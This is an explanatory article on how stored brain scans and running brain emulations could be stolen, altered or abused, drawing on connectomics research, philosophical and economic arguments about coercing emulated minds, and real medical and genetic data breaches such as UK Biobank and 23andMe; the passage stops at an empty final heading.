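# Computer security threats to stored brain scans and running emulations

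## What are brain scans and emulations, and what about them needs protecting?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing the workings of a particular brain in software. Researchers would record the brain's structure in fine detail, build a computer model from that record, and run the model, which would behave closely enough to the original to stand in for it. The record, called a brain scan, would be a collection of files, and the running model, called an emulation, would be a program on someone's computers. Criminals, spies and careless employees already steal, leak, alter and destroy other files and programs, and they could do the same to brain scans and emulations.

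Nobody has emulated a human brain. Claims about attacks on emulated people therefore assume that emulation would work, and they rest on argument or on measurements from existing systems that partly resemble it, such as medical records, cloud servers, neural implants and AI models. Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether human emulation is feasible and whether an emulation would be conscious. Even if an emulation were not conscious, and so could not suffer, a thief who stole a copy could still extract the original person's secrets, impersonate that person or use their skills without pay, and a saboteur could corrupt or erase the copy.

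### From a brain to a program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into recording what a brain does, mapping its structure, and modelling it on a computer. Recording comes first because it needs a living brain. Electrodes or fluorescent indicators pick up the activity of individual neurons (nerve cells), and modellers later use these recordings to set the model's parameters and test it. In larval zebrafish, recordings cover about 80% of the brain, but too slowly to catch every signal. In people, such recordings are made only in clinical settings and cover only tiny volumes of tissue.

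The next steps destroy the brain. After death, technicians preserve the tissue's structure chemically, remove the brain and cut it into sections that are often tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope images every section sharply enough to show single synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Software then lines up the images and follows each neuron from one section to the next. One such tool, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe in *A connectomics milestone*, starts from a single pixel and finds the other pixels that belong to the same object. It makes mistakes, so people check and correct the tracing by hand, a slow job called proofreading. The result is a connectome, the wiring diagram of a nervous system.

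A wiring diagram lists which neurons connect, but a working model must also specify how readily each neuron fires and how strongly each synapse acts. Electron microscopy reveals little about the molecules that determine these properties. Modellers therefore choose equations for the cells and adjust the unknown quantities until the model reproduces recordings of neural activity. Where they have no recordings, they must infer the quantities from structure alone. Zanichelli and colleagues count that inference among the field's unsolved problems, and a model of a human brain would depend almost entirely on it. Finally, the modellers connect the model to a robotic or simulated body. The model receives input from the body's senses and moves the body, which changes what the body senses next.

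A simulation only has to match the original's outputs, by whatever means, while an emulation must match them by reproducing the causes inside the brain, at some chosen level of biological detail. Zanichelli and colleagues take this distinction from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who wrote the field's first roadmap in 2008. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary would probably make up an answer if a user asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A thief who stole the diary model would get roughly what was in the diary, but one who stole a faithful emulation could question it about things the original person never wrote down.

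### The science in late 2026

In March 2026, a video of a virtual fruit fly walking, grooming itself and eating banana spread widely online, and Michael Andregg, the head of the startup Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon's later technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes a more modest claim. The fly's brain is a model that Eon team member Philip Shiu and other researchers had already published. They built it from the connectome in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), which comes from one seven-day-old female and covers 139,255 neurons in the version that *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* lists as the latest.

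The model represents each neuron with little more than one number, its voltage. Incoming signals push the number up or down, and it drifts back towards a resting value. When it crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the number resets. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, to the matching sensory neurons. It then reads the activity of a few neurons that, in a real fly, carry commands from the brain to the body. Ready-made controllers, trained to imitate a fly's gait, turn those commands into leg movements.

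Eon Systems calls the visual activity in the video somewhat "decorative", because it hardly affects behaviour, and says learning, hormonal change and internal state are largely missing. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an article in the brain preservation newsletter Preserving Hope, argues that a script with three rules (groom if dusty, feed on touching sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. That seems right, since the video can't show whether the brain model produces the behaviour or only selects from ready-made behaviours. The criticism doesn't undermine an earlier and more interesting result, that the brain model, built mostly from wiring data, predicts which neurons respond to particular sensations. Still, the model is some way from an emulation. On Zanichelli and colleagues' scale, a network whose connections never change counts, in that respect, as pure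 simulation.

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) presents a later, larger map, which traces 166,691 neurons through the brain and nerve cord (the insect counterpart of the spinal cord) of a male fly. The journal *Cell* published the work in September 2026. Imaging took seven microscopes 13 months, and proofreading took about 44 person-years. Only 40.1% of the detected connections have a proofread neuron at both ends, or about 125 million, which is the total Januszewski and Jain give for the map. The map includes the nerve cord, which Eon's fly lacks and replaces with ready-made controllers. But a wiring diagram does not by itself establish that anyone can make it behave like a fly.

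Nothing comparable exists for a mammal. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest human sample at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, and proofreaders had finished only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Recent work on larval zebrafish cost around $100 per neuron. At that price, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that the first emulations of simple organisms such as flies will arrive within years, and Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human one is a few decades away.

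Stanford University's Digital Brain Project, which began on 2 November 2026, has a different aim, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) calls the project's product a "digital twin". The team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) explains that the team needs two instruments because a powerful MRI scanner locates brain activity well but times it poorly, while a helmet of magnetic sensors times it to the millisecond but locates it poorly. On 11 November the team was still waiting for an ethics board's approval to recruit participants.

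The MRI scanner resolves detail at the scale of a millimetre, and microscopists found those 16,000 cells in one cubic millimetre of human cortex. The project's page, Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), hypothesises that a model forced to match both kinds of recording, along with people's behaviour, could reach a finer resolution than either, perhaps rivalling electrodes inside the brain. Even if the hypothesis holds, the model would predict brain activity without anyone having mapped a participant's synapses.

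Other "digital twins" are even further from emulation. *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (Bai, 2025) applies the term to a model of the mouse visual cortex that predicts how neurons respond to images. *覆盖十六个国家十八岁至百岁参与者，近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建* (张, 2026), a November report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes 6,986 human twins, one for each participant in a study across 16 countries. Each twin consists of 90 connected brain regions, and the researchers tuned its settings until its simulated MRI signal resembled the participant's real one. The team has shared its code and the models' parameters. A stranger might learn something about a participant's health from such a file, but could not use it to run an emulation of the participant.

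### Scan, snapshot and running emulation

A thief could take several different things from an emulation project such as Eon's fly. The scan is the stack of microscope images, together with the wiring diagram that software and proofreaders derived from it. It records the brain's structure at one moment but not its activity. A snapshot is a saved copy of a running emulation's complete state. For the fly, that state consists of the current voltage of every neuron, the signals travelling between neurons, and the position of the body. The emulation is the process that updates this state on a host, which is the hardware and system software it runs on.

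A snapshot of the fly has little lasting value because the fly barely learns, and anyone can get the same fly by restarting the model from the wiring diagram. A faithful human emulation would learn, so its connections would change as it ran. A snapshot taken ten years after the person's death would hold ten years of memories that the scan lacks, including any passwords and confidences from that time. The snapshot would also be easier to use, because it should restart on any compatible host with enough computing power, whereas a scan couldn't run until somebody had done all the modelling.

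A running emulation also perceives, speaks and acts through a live connection to the world. An attacker could interfere with that connection without copying anything.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually describe what needs protecting in terms of three properties. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means that the data has not been changed without authorisation. Availability means that users can get to the data or service when they need it. The table applies these definitions to a human scan and a human emulation. Neither exists, so its entries are based on reasoning.

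| Property | Stored scan | Running emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Nobody reads or copies the files without permission | Nobody inspects its state, listens in on it or takes a snapshot without permission |
| Integrity | The files stay exactly as the scanning team left them | Its state changes only through the model's own rules and genuine inputs |
| Availability | An intact copy, and any key needed to open it, exists when someone wants to start an emulation | It keeps running at a usable speed, with its senses and means of communication connected |

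Integrity differs most between the columns. A custodian, meaning the person or organisation that holds a scan or operates a host, can compute a short cryptographic fingerprint of a scan and keep it somewhere safe. If anyone alters the scan, a new fingerprint will not match the stored one. This method does not work for a running emulation, because its state is meant to change every millisecond. The custodian would instead have to check that each change came about in the right way, which is much harder.

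Protecting one of these properties can also make another harder to protect. Nobody can rescan a brain that the first scan destroyed, so a prudent custodian would keep several copies of the scan in different places, but each extra copy gives a thief another opportunity to steal it.

A custodian who lawfully holds a scan could start an emulation from it (an act known as instantiation) without the person's consent. This serious wrong does not fit well under confidentiality, integrity or availability, because no data has leaked, the files are unchanged, and they remain available to everyone entitled to them. If a hospital misused a medical record, we would call it misuse of data and perhaps fine the hospital, but misusing a scan in this way would create a running copy of the patient. Protecting a scan therefore has to include control over who may run it as well as who may read it.

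### Threat models

How well a protection works depends on the attacker, so security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of what they want to protect, from whom, and against which kinds of attack. It also lists what they have decided not to defend against.

A clinic might encrypt its patients' brain scans and keep the keys on another machine in the same building. This protects the scans well if the threat model includes only a burglar who steals the disks, but it does almost nothing against a dishonest administrator who can log in to both machines. Giving each patient's family the only key to that patient's scan would stop the administrator, but if the family lost the key, they would lose the patient too.

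The first possible attacker to consider for a running emulation is whoever operates the host computer. On an ordinary computer, the operator can pause a program, copy its memory, change its inputs or switch it off without breaking in. The patient's family could keep the key to a stored scan from the clinic, but an emulation has to run on a computer that someone operates.

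## Why might an emulated person be more exposed to attack than a person with a body?

The philosopher Anders Sandberg thinks an emulation would be much more vulnerable than a person with a body. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he argues that anyone with access to the system it runs on could erase or change it, that its survival would depend on hardware it might not control, and that someone could copy it illicitly without being detected. People with bodies also rely on things that others control, such as food, electricity and hospitals, but anyone who wants to injure them usually has to get close, and the injury tends to leave a mark.

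Dependence on hardware is the most familiar of these problems, since a patient on a ventilator also depends on a machine that someone else can switch off. But an intruder could also rewrite an emulation's memories or copy the emulation, which a nurse can't do to a patient. Reading a computer's memory need not change what it holds, so nothing in the emulation's experience would reveal that it had been copied. A custodian might still notice an unfamiliar login or a burst of network traffic, so Sandberg's word "undetectable" fits the victim's position better than the custodian's. This argument concerns what an intruder could do after getting in, not how hard it would be to get in.

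Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, describe how far such access could go if the victim were a conscious program living in a simulated world. The operator of that world would have "godlike powers" over its inhabitants, and could adjust their psychological parameters, cause disasters, bring back the dead and change the past by returning to a save point. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that the operator would also have a god's obligations, probably including a duty to prevent needless suffering, but an attacker with the operator's password would gain the same powers without accepting those obligations.

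Saved snapshots would be especially useful to an attacker. Suppose an emulated lawyer refuses to reveal a client's secret. An interrogator could save a snapshot of the lawyer, try one approach, and if that failed, restore the snapshot and try another. The lawyer would not remember any of the earlier attempts.

Changing an emulation's psychology might be harder than erasing or copying it. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), an economist's forecast of a society of emulations, assumes that brains will remain poorly understood and that engineers will find only a limited set of useful tweaks. If so, an attacker could erase, copy or rewind an emulation without knowing how to turn it into a loyal employee. But attackers might learn how. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) points out that exact copies would allow experiments. An attacker could try different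 manipulations on different copies of a person, then apply whatever worked to all the others.

### Vulnerability as a matter of degree

Bartlomiej Chomanski, another philosopher, takes Sandberg's argument as a starting point and asks which institutions could make emulations safer. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, begins with a definition from the political philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. On this definition, B is vulnerable to A if and only if:

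1. B lacks something that B needs in order to flourish, or that forms part of flourishing.
2. B can get it only from A.
3. A has the discretion to withhold it.

An emulation might depend on others for computing time. If one company owns the only suitable computer and may switch it off whenever it likes, the emulation is completely vulnerable to that company.

Chomanski turns the all-or-nothing definition of vulnerability into a matter of degree by relaxing each condition. An emulation is less vulnerable if it needs something less badly (for example, a faster processor when it already has an adequate one), if several independent suppliers could provide it, or if rules limit when a supplier may refuse. He expects emulations to be far more vulnerable than most adults. Small children are similarly dependent but grow out of it, whereas an emulation could have an adult's mind and remain as dependent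 as a toddler for its entire existence. Adults also choose many of their dependencies, for example by boarding a plane, but nobody can ask an emulation's permission before creating it. However, if the emulation counted as the same person as the one whose brain was scanned, that person could arrange protection by contract before the scan.

He argues that whether it is wrong to create someone so vulnerable depends on what other people are likely to do with their power. To show this, he imagines a device hidden in a person's body that lets whoever holds the remote control change that person's mood, intelligence or personality, or kill them with a switch.

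In a case called GENIE 1, a genie offers to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise probably never develop, into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The child will carry the device, and a man named Balthasar will have sole control of it, with no conditions on its use. Because everyone in Balthasar's world always does what justice requires, Chomanski thinks it is permissible for the genie to make the offer and for Balthasar to accept it. In GENIE 2, the offer is the same but people are thoroughly selfish and often cruel. It is then wrong to make or accept the offer, and appointing inspectors would not help, because they would be just as cruel.

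Real people are somewhere in between, so he wants institutions that make it in people's own interest to treat emulations well. The comparison leaves out the danger of theft, because the device never fails and only Balthasar can operate it. A real custodian could be as honest as anyone in GENIE 1 and still have the remote control stolen.

Sandberg suggested giving emulations strict privacy protection and ownership or legal protection of the hardware they run on, and perhaps using encryption or tamper-resistant machines. Chomanski replies that fallible people would have to introduce and enforce these protections. He has the same doubt about licensing the creators of emulations and inspecting their work. He argues that interest groups could capture the licensing office, and cites studies in which mandatory reporting and child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. The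 record of research ethics boards is also unclear, partly because researchers lack workable criteria for judging them. Democratic oversight might help, but he doubts voters would know or care enough about emulations to challenge bad policies.

He prefers competition among protectors. Emulations would earn money and use some of it to hire protection agencies, which would have a reason to look for mistreated emulations because each one would be a potential customer. Countries could also compete by offering good conditions in return for tax revenue. An emulation unhappy with its protector could switch. Emulated cats and dogs couldn't sign contracts, so he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He calls this a sketch and admits he doesn't know how to stop countries from attracting research by narrowing their definition of abuse.

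The evidence for this preference is one-sided. He gives reasons to doubt some central institutions but offers no comparable record for competing agencies, let alone ones whose clients live inside someone else's computer.

### Would more hosts make emulations safer?

Competition helps most with things an emulation needs from a supplier, such as computing time. An emulation needs only one good host, so each additional host makes it easier to leave a bad one. But secrecy gets harder to keep as copies are added, because each copy of an emulation or scan gives a thief another opportunity.

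Suppose, purely for illustration, that each host has a 5% chance per year of a break-in that lets the intruder steal or destroy whatever it holds, and that break-ins at different hosts are independent. An emulation with a copy on only one host then has a 5% chance per year of being stolen and at most a 5% chance of being destroyed. With copies on five hosts, intruders have about a 23% chance per year of being able to steal at least one copy, but only about a one in three million chance of being able to destroy all five. For *n* hosts, each with a yearly break-in probability of *p*, the probability of at least one break-in is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the probability of a break-in at every host is *p*^*n*.

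The calculation generously assumes that attacks on the five hosts succeed or fail independently. Bostrom and Shulman warn that cyberattacks might favour striking many targets at once, because systems share flaws or rely on the same infrastructure. If all five hosts ran the same software, a single flaw could expose them all, and the extra copies would protect against destruction much less than the calculation suggests.

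An emulation could instead live on one host at a time and move whenever it was dissatisfied, which is closer to what Chomanski has in mind. But every move would give another operator its complete state, and the old host might secretly keep a copy, which would still be with the host it had wanted to escape. Leaving would also require some cooperation from the current host, which would carry all of the emulation's messages, including any request for help from a rival host.

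A single central authority would have fewer sites to guard and could guard them better. But an intruder might reach everyone at once, and if the authority became abusive, its residents would have nowhere else to go. Chomanski's conclusion therefore seems stronger against abusive custodians than against thieves. Protecting emulations from both would require many hosts to choose from but few holding a copy at any one time, and a former host would need to show convincingly that it had deleted its copy.

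### Who might attack, and why?

Hanson defines mind-theft as taking a copy of an emulation without its consent, and gives four reasons why most emulations would fear it: torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) warns that one stolen copy could become "millions of illicit copies tortured into working as slaves". The lost investment is the cost of developing a valuable worker. The essay compares trained emulations to commercial software, whose makers charge well above the cost of another copy to recover what they spent on development. A thief who had paid nothing for the training could charge much less.

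These fears suggest several kinds of attacker. The table is based on reasoning about motives, since nobody has yet had an emulation to steal.

| Attacker | What they might want | How they might get access |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Unpaid labour, passwords, material for blackmail | Breaking in or bribing an employee |
| Business rivals | An expert without the cost of training one | Breaking in or recruiting an insider |
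| States | Secrets, political loyalty, another country's workforce | Breaking in or ordering a custodian to cooperate |
| Personal enemies and zealots | Revenge or punishment | Breaking in or buying a stolen copy |
| Employees and contractors | Money, revenge, satisfaction of curiosity | Using access they already have for their work |
| The custodian | Profit from extra copies or from neglecting existing ones | Operating the host |

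States might have a motive for conquest that they lack today. Bostrom and Shulman observe that massacring a human population destroys the economic production a conqueror might want, but an invader could replace a population of digital minds, leave the hardware intact, and take over production. They also think a country's wealth might consist largely of the knowledge and skills in its digital minds, so a single act of piracy could cause an enormous loss. They compare the harm piracy does to the copied mind with kidnapping and human trafficking.

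The research organisation RAND ranks potential thieves of AI models by capability, but employees and custodians may need little technical skill because they already have access. A technician with even a small amount of access could copy one snapshot onto a private drive and later do anything to that copy that a foreign intelligence service could.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may need something like child protection services for digital minds, as well as the power to monitor privately owned computers. Chomanski would presumably see this as another fallible authority. Criminals would also have a strong reason to bribe or hack an inspector who could look inside any computer. As a partial answer, Bostrom and Shulman suggest an inspector that is itself a digital mind and discards its memories of each inspection after reporting whether it found a crime. This would limit leaks of private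 information if nobody had tampered with the inspector.

### Would enslaving emulations pay?

The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) expects a large majority of emulations to be slaves in effect, because the humans who create them would act out of self-interest. Those humans would initially decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. They could choose docile people, and he thinks neither the public nor the law would have much sympathy for software. In his view, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that employers don't know how much each worker can do. An owner of emulations could find out by running a few dozen copies under threat of death, and then demand the same performance from all the others under threat of pain.

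Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he considers this prospect good news for humans, but readers who disagree about consciousness can still accept his prediction about how owners would behave. Hanson expects mind-theft to inspire great moral outrage and charity efforts. That doesn't quite answer Caplan, whose doubts are about humans, because the outrage would arise in a society made up mostly of emulations. Peter McCluskey raised a better objection in a comment on Caplan's post. Emulations might run so fast that an owner who checked on them once a day would see them only once every three or four years of the emulations' time. An owner might use other emulations as guards, but someone would have to watch those guards too.

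Hanson also doubts that slavery would be profitable. A slave-owner's profit is roughly the wage a free worker would earn minus the cost of keeping the slave. Hanson's blog post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* gives an example in which an emulation costs $10 a year to create and the market wage is $100. Someone who secretly enslaved one would gain up to $90 a year. If competition between copies pushed the wage down to nearly $10, the owner would gain almost nothing and would still have to hide and guard the captive. The post draws on the economist Paul Krugman's account of Russian serfdom, which spread mainly in the 16th century, when new land made labour scarce and would otherwise have pushed wages up. By the same reasoning, a minimum wage for emulations could increase the temptation to enslave them secretly.

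A captor would still make some profit from emulations that earned low wages. Hanson predicts that almost all wages would fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. At the top of that range, a worker who cost $10 a year to run would earn $40, and a captor could keep up to $30 before paying for secrecy and guards. A million copies could bring in up to $30 million a year. Hanson expects wages to fall this far only by the time about 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs as emulations. Before then, the few emulations in existence could earn much more, and theft would be most profitable when custodians had the least experience preventing it.

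Hanson's *The Future of Slavery*, the post Caplan was replying to, adds that strict control through pain is suited to work like rowing a galley or picking cotton. Most emulations would have complex jobs, where motivation matters more and sabotage is easier, so he thinks coercion would usually be inefficient. But he concedes that it might work better for some jobs and that, if the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive slave could fill all those jobs. A criminal gang would likewise need to steal only one suitable worker to copy.

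Low wages would also weaken the protection agencies that Chomanski proposes, because workers who earned little more than their running costs could afford little security. Low wages wouldn't deter a spy, a blackmailer or a torturer, who doesn't care what the victim could earn. Another reader of Caplan's post imagined a religion that acquired a copy of a supposed sinner and ran it in an endless simulated hell, an attack that wouldn't need to make money.

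### Could an emulation be harder to kill than a body?

A person with a body can be in only one place and can't replace a destroyed brain, but an emulation might escape both limits. Hanson suggests that if hardware let operators read and write a complete brain state, emulations could change brains and bodies, travel over ordinary communication lines and keep backups, giving those who could afford it "near immortality". A technician could replace a failed chip, and an emulation could return to an earlier snapshot if someone tampered with its memories.

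Hanson later estimated that emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time. If an attacker destroyed such an emulation's host but not its archive, the emulation might lose only its last few minutes of memory, which is far less harm than a gunman would do by shooting a person in the head. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg described such losses of memory as "partial deaths", which do not seem as bad as ordinary ones.

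Anyone who thinks that a person ends when the program stops would see a restored backup as a replacement, not as survival. Bostrom and Shulman, however, believe that an emulation could constitute survival for the person emulated, much as someone survives a coma. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure how much copying should affect our judgement of a death. They think that if someone split into five nearly identical people and one died ten minutes later, the death would seem less tragic than that of a person who had no copies. But they also suggest that if an 80-year-old had ten years left to live and an artificial twin had a thousand, the twin's death would arguably be worse. A long-lived emulation could therefore have much more to lose if an attacker destroyed every backup.

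A thief can copy an emulation and leave the original running, so the theft may go unnoticed. When a person with a body is kidnapped, their family can see that they are missing and call the police. Backups don't solve this problem, because restoring the original wouldn't free the stolen copy.

Some proposed defences would make a captured emulation destroy itself. Hanson imagined emulations living in physical bodies, with "skulls" that would self-destruct if anyone broke into them. *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading*, an essay from the think tank IEET that favours the technology, calls for encryption, a location-finder and a self-erase function in case of theft. An emulation might accept such a device if it had a recent backup elsewhere, but a thief could then target the backup.

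## How could a stored brain scan leak, and what would it reveal?

A copied scan could not erase itself, as a captured emulation might, because it is only data until someone runs it. A custodian could encrypt the scan in storage, but the software and people who trace its neurons have to read it, so it would spend months or years unencrypted on many machines. The evidence about how a scan might leak comes from custodians of medical images, health records and genetic data. They have lost control of data through stolen passwords, careless colleagues and misconfigured servers, and one sold its data after going bankrupt.

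### Imaging and transfer

A thief could copy a brain scan while it is still being made, because imaging takes so long. *On human nanoscale synaptome*, a study of how much storage a map of human synapses would need, describes a project in which five microscopes took almost six months to image one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Each microscope produced 3.6 terabytes a day. Someone who broke into the laboratory's network early on could copy the images as they arrived, and a technician could copy them onto a spare drive.

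Devices that record from living brains already have a history of poor security. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces*, describes their software as having an "enormous and unguarded attack surface". A 2022 study by the same group found more than 300 vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker might exploit. The study did not count thefts, and electron microscopes run different software, so its findings may not apply to them.

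The laboratory would send the images to a computing centre. Hospitals have sent images between machines for decades using DICOM, a standard for both the file format and the way scanners, archives and viewing stations exchange files. Its designers assumed a closed hospital network. A DICOM server can check who is connecting, but the standard doesn't require it to, and many products arrive with the check switched off. If an administrator connects such a server to the internet, perhaps so that a radiologist can work from home, a stranger may be able to search it by patient name and download the matching images.

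Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, searched the internet for these servers in January 2026 and found 3,979. None used encryption, all accepted connections without a password, and 1,551 had known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. Some apparent servers were decoys that security researchers run to observe attackers, and removing these and other false signals cut the count by 39%. For ethical reasons the team never requested patient data, so some of the servers that accepted a connection might still have refused to send an image.

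In 2019 the security company Greenbone Networks examined 2,300 online image archives to see what could be downloaded. According to NetSec.News' *Unsecured Online PACS Makes 400 Million Medical Images Freely Accessible*, 590 of them required no authentication, and anyone with the right viewing software could have downloaded 399.5 million images. Yazdanmehr (2023), in *Millions of Patient Records at Risk*, counted 16.1 million exposed records with personal details such as names and addresses, and 43.5 million with health information.

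Hospitals have had more than ten years of warnings about exposed servers. *Image security remains 'significant global problem'* (Ridley, 2015) reported on a search that had found nearly 2,800 medical-image servers without a firewall, over 700 of them fully open. The studies used different methods, so their totals don't establish a trend. Much of the exposure comes from neglect. About half the servers that Yaben and colleagues found showed no sign of maintenance over five months, and telling the owners led to only modest improvement. TrendAI's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, a security vendor's study from late 2025, found 321 machines running a 2009 version of one image viewer.

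It is much less clear how often anyone exploits exposed servers. Yaben and colleagues also ran decoy servers for 324 days, and most visitors who tested the connection never tried to take any images. The researchers suspect that skilled attackers recognised the decoys and left. Other visitors may only have been counting servers, as the researchers were.

A brain-scanning centre would probably use different software, since electron microscopists don't store their images in the format hospitals use for X-rays. But its administrators could just as easily leave an optional password check switched off, or forget a server that a departed colleague had set up.

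### Processing and sharing

Tracing the neurons in a scan would give many more people access to it. Proofreading the male fruit fly's wiring took about 44 person-years, and a human brain has roughly 500,000 times as many neurons. Software will presumably do most of the proofreading by the time anyone attempts a human brain, but if people had to do even a small fraction of it, thousands of them would need to see parts of the scan, probably at many institutions.

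Connectomics researchers are used to publishing their data. The Lichtman laboratory at Harvard and Google released H01, a scan of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, for anyone to explore in a web browser. This has helped other scientists, and it is hard to see what a stranger could learn about the donor from so little tissue. A scan of a whole brain could reveal much more, so researchers would need to keep it private.

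Data can leak after a custodian approves access to it, as happened at UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on more than 500,000 volunteers. It gives researchers data without names or addresses, and their institutions sign agreements on how they will use it. In April 2026, sellers offered the data on an Alibaba shopping site in China. Chief executive Rory Collins traced it to three research institutions that had obtained it legitimately, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026). The leak required no hacking, according to Xtalks' *500,000 UK Biobank Records Leaked and Listed for Sale on Alibaba*. The British government said nobody had bought the data.

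Researchers had already leaked parts of the same collection by accident. The Next Web describes a Guardian investigation that found researchers had posted UK Biobank data on the code-sharing site GitHub, apparently while sharing their programs. One file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. Between July and December 2025, UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices requesting removal, but removing a file doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

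After the Alibaba listings, UK Biobank suspended access and tightened its limits on the size of files that researchers could export. In November 2026 the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported that UK Biobank would reopen in stages, with stricter vetting of researchers and institutions and more active monitoring. These changes should make large leaks harder, but they can't stop approved researchers from misusing the data they can still export.

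The custodian might also use the data in ways its subjects never agreed to. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* reports that companies trained AI on tens of millions of hours of brainwave recordings without users' explicit consent. Governments have begun to pay attention to such practices. LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* summarises recommendations for protecting brain data that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, shared in October 2026.

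### The archive

After the tracing was finished, the scan would sit in an archive, perhaps for decades, and a thief might need only a valid password to get it. An attacker used stolen passwords to get into 23andMe, a mail-order DNA testing company with about 14.9 million customers. The method was credential stuffing, which means automatically trying login details stolen from other websites in case people have reused their passwords.

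*Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2025) reports that an attacker entered 18,222 accounts between April and September 2023 and through them reached the data of 6,984,430 customers, about 380 for every account. The attacker could reach so many people because of an optional feature called DNA Relatives, through which customers shared their names, locations, birth years and ancestry with genetic relatives, sometimes thousands of them. 23andMe had made a second login check optional to avoid inconveniencing customers, and fewer than 22% of customers used one or signed in through another provider.

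23andMe also missed several warnings, according to the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. On 6 July the attacker logged in more than a million times, mostly to a single account, and the website stopped working. In August someone wrote to the company claiming to have over 300 terabytes of data on 10 million customers, and a seller offered a similar collection for $50 million. 23andMe's security staff thought a screenshot posted as proof matched genuine DNA Relatives pages, but closed the case because it "looks to have been a hoax". They started a full investigation in October, after an employee saw customers' data for sale on Reddit.

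The August claim was probably exaggerated, because 23andMe later found no evidence that anyone had taken the raw DNA data of 10 million people. Among British customers, the attacker accessed the DNA Relatives profiles of 120,031 people but the raw genetic data of only two. Most of the damage came from the small profiles that the website displayed.

Staff who already have access to stored scans don't need to steal a password. *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that NHS hospital trusts have investigated 2,914 patient-data breaches since 2021 and referred 409 of them to the regulator. Trusts monitor access to records differently, so some have probably missed breaches that others would have caught. A curious employee at a brain archive would have access to more personal information than a hospital clerk does.

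### Backups, disposal and bankruptcy

Backups are easy to forget. Of the 3,627 exposed medical-image servers in TrendAI's study, 1,119 were on cloud platforms, where hospitals often keep archives or disaster-recovery copies. The cloud company may offer good protection, but the hospital has to configure it correctly, and a single wrong setting can expose the server to the whole internet. Staff might notice something odd about the main archive because they use it every day, but they have little reason to open the backup.

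A scan could also leak after its custodian tries to dispose of it. A discarded drive still holds the scan unless someone wiped or destroyed the drive, or encrypted the scan from the start and later destroyed the key. The custodian would also have to find every working copy that proofreaders and software had made. Some forms of electron microscopy leave the brain slices intact, so the laboratory might still have the original tissue after deleting every file, and anyone who obtained the tissue could image it again.

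23andMe's bankruptcy in March 2025 raised both problems, because the company held saliva samples as well as data. It put its assets up for auction, and Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025) reports that a nonprofit led by co-founder Anne Wojcicki bid $305 million, nearly $50 million more than the drug company Regeneron. Regeneron would have received the genetic data if the nonprofit had failed to complete the purchase. The sale included data from more than 13 million customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Wins Approval of $305 Million Genetic Data Asset Sale* (2025), so the price was about $23 per customer.

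Several states objected to the sale of 23andMe because they wanted customers to keep full control of their genetic information. OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025) reports that Judge Brian Walsh approved it anyway, writing that it "involves a sale of customer data only in a technical sense". His description seems fair for this sale, since the buyer had the same founder and promised to let people go on deleting their data, but that depended on who won the auction. A company that wanted cheap labour would have a strong reason to bid for a failed brain archive.

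23andMe's customers could delete their data before the sale, but someone whose brain had been sliced up after death would have to rely on relatives or on a contract that bound every later owner. Fines might not help much either. The UK regulator reduced its proposed penalty from £4.59 million to £2.31 million after considering the company's worsening finances. In July 2026 a bankruptcy judge approved $46.75 million for victims of the breach, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves $46.75 Million Payout for 23andMe Data Breach Victims* (2026). The company no longer owned the data by October, when the California Attorney General's Office announced a further $6 million settlement in *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation* (2026). That settlement was still awaiting court approval.

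### Is a scan too big to steal?

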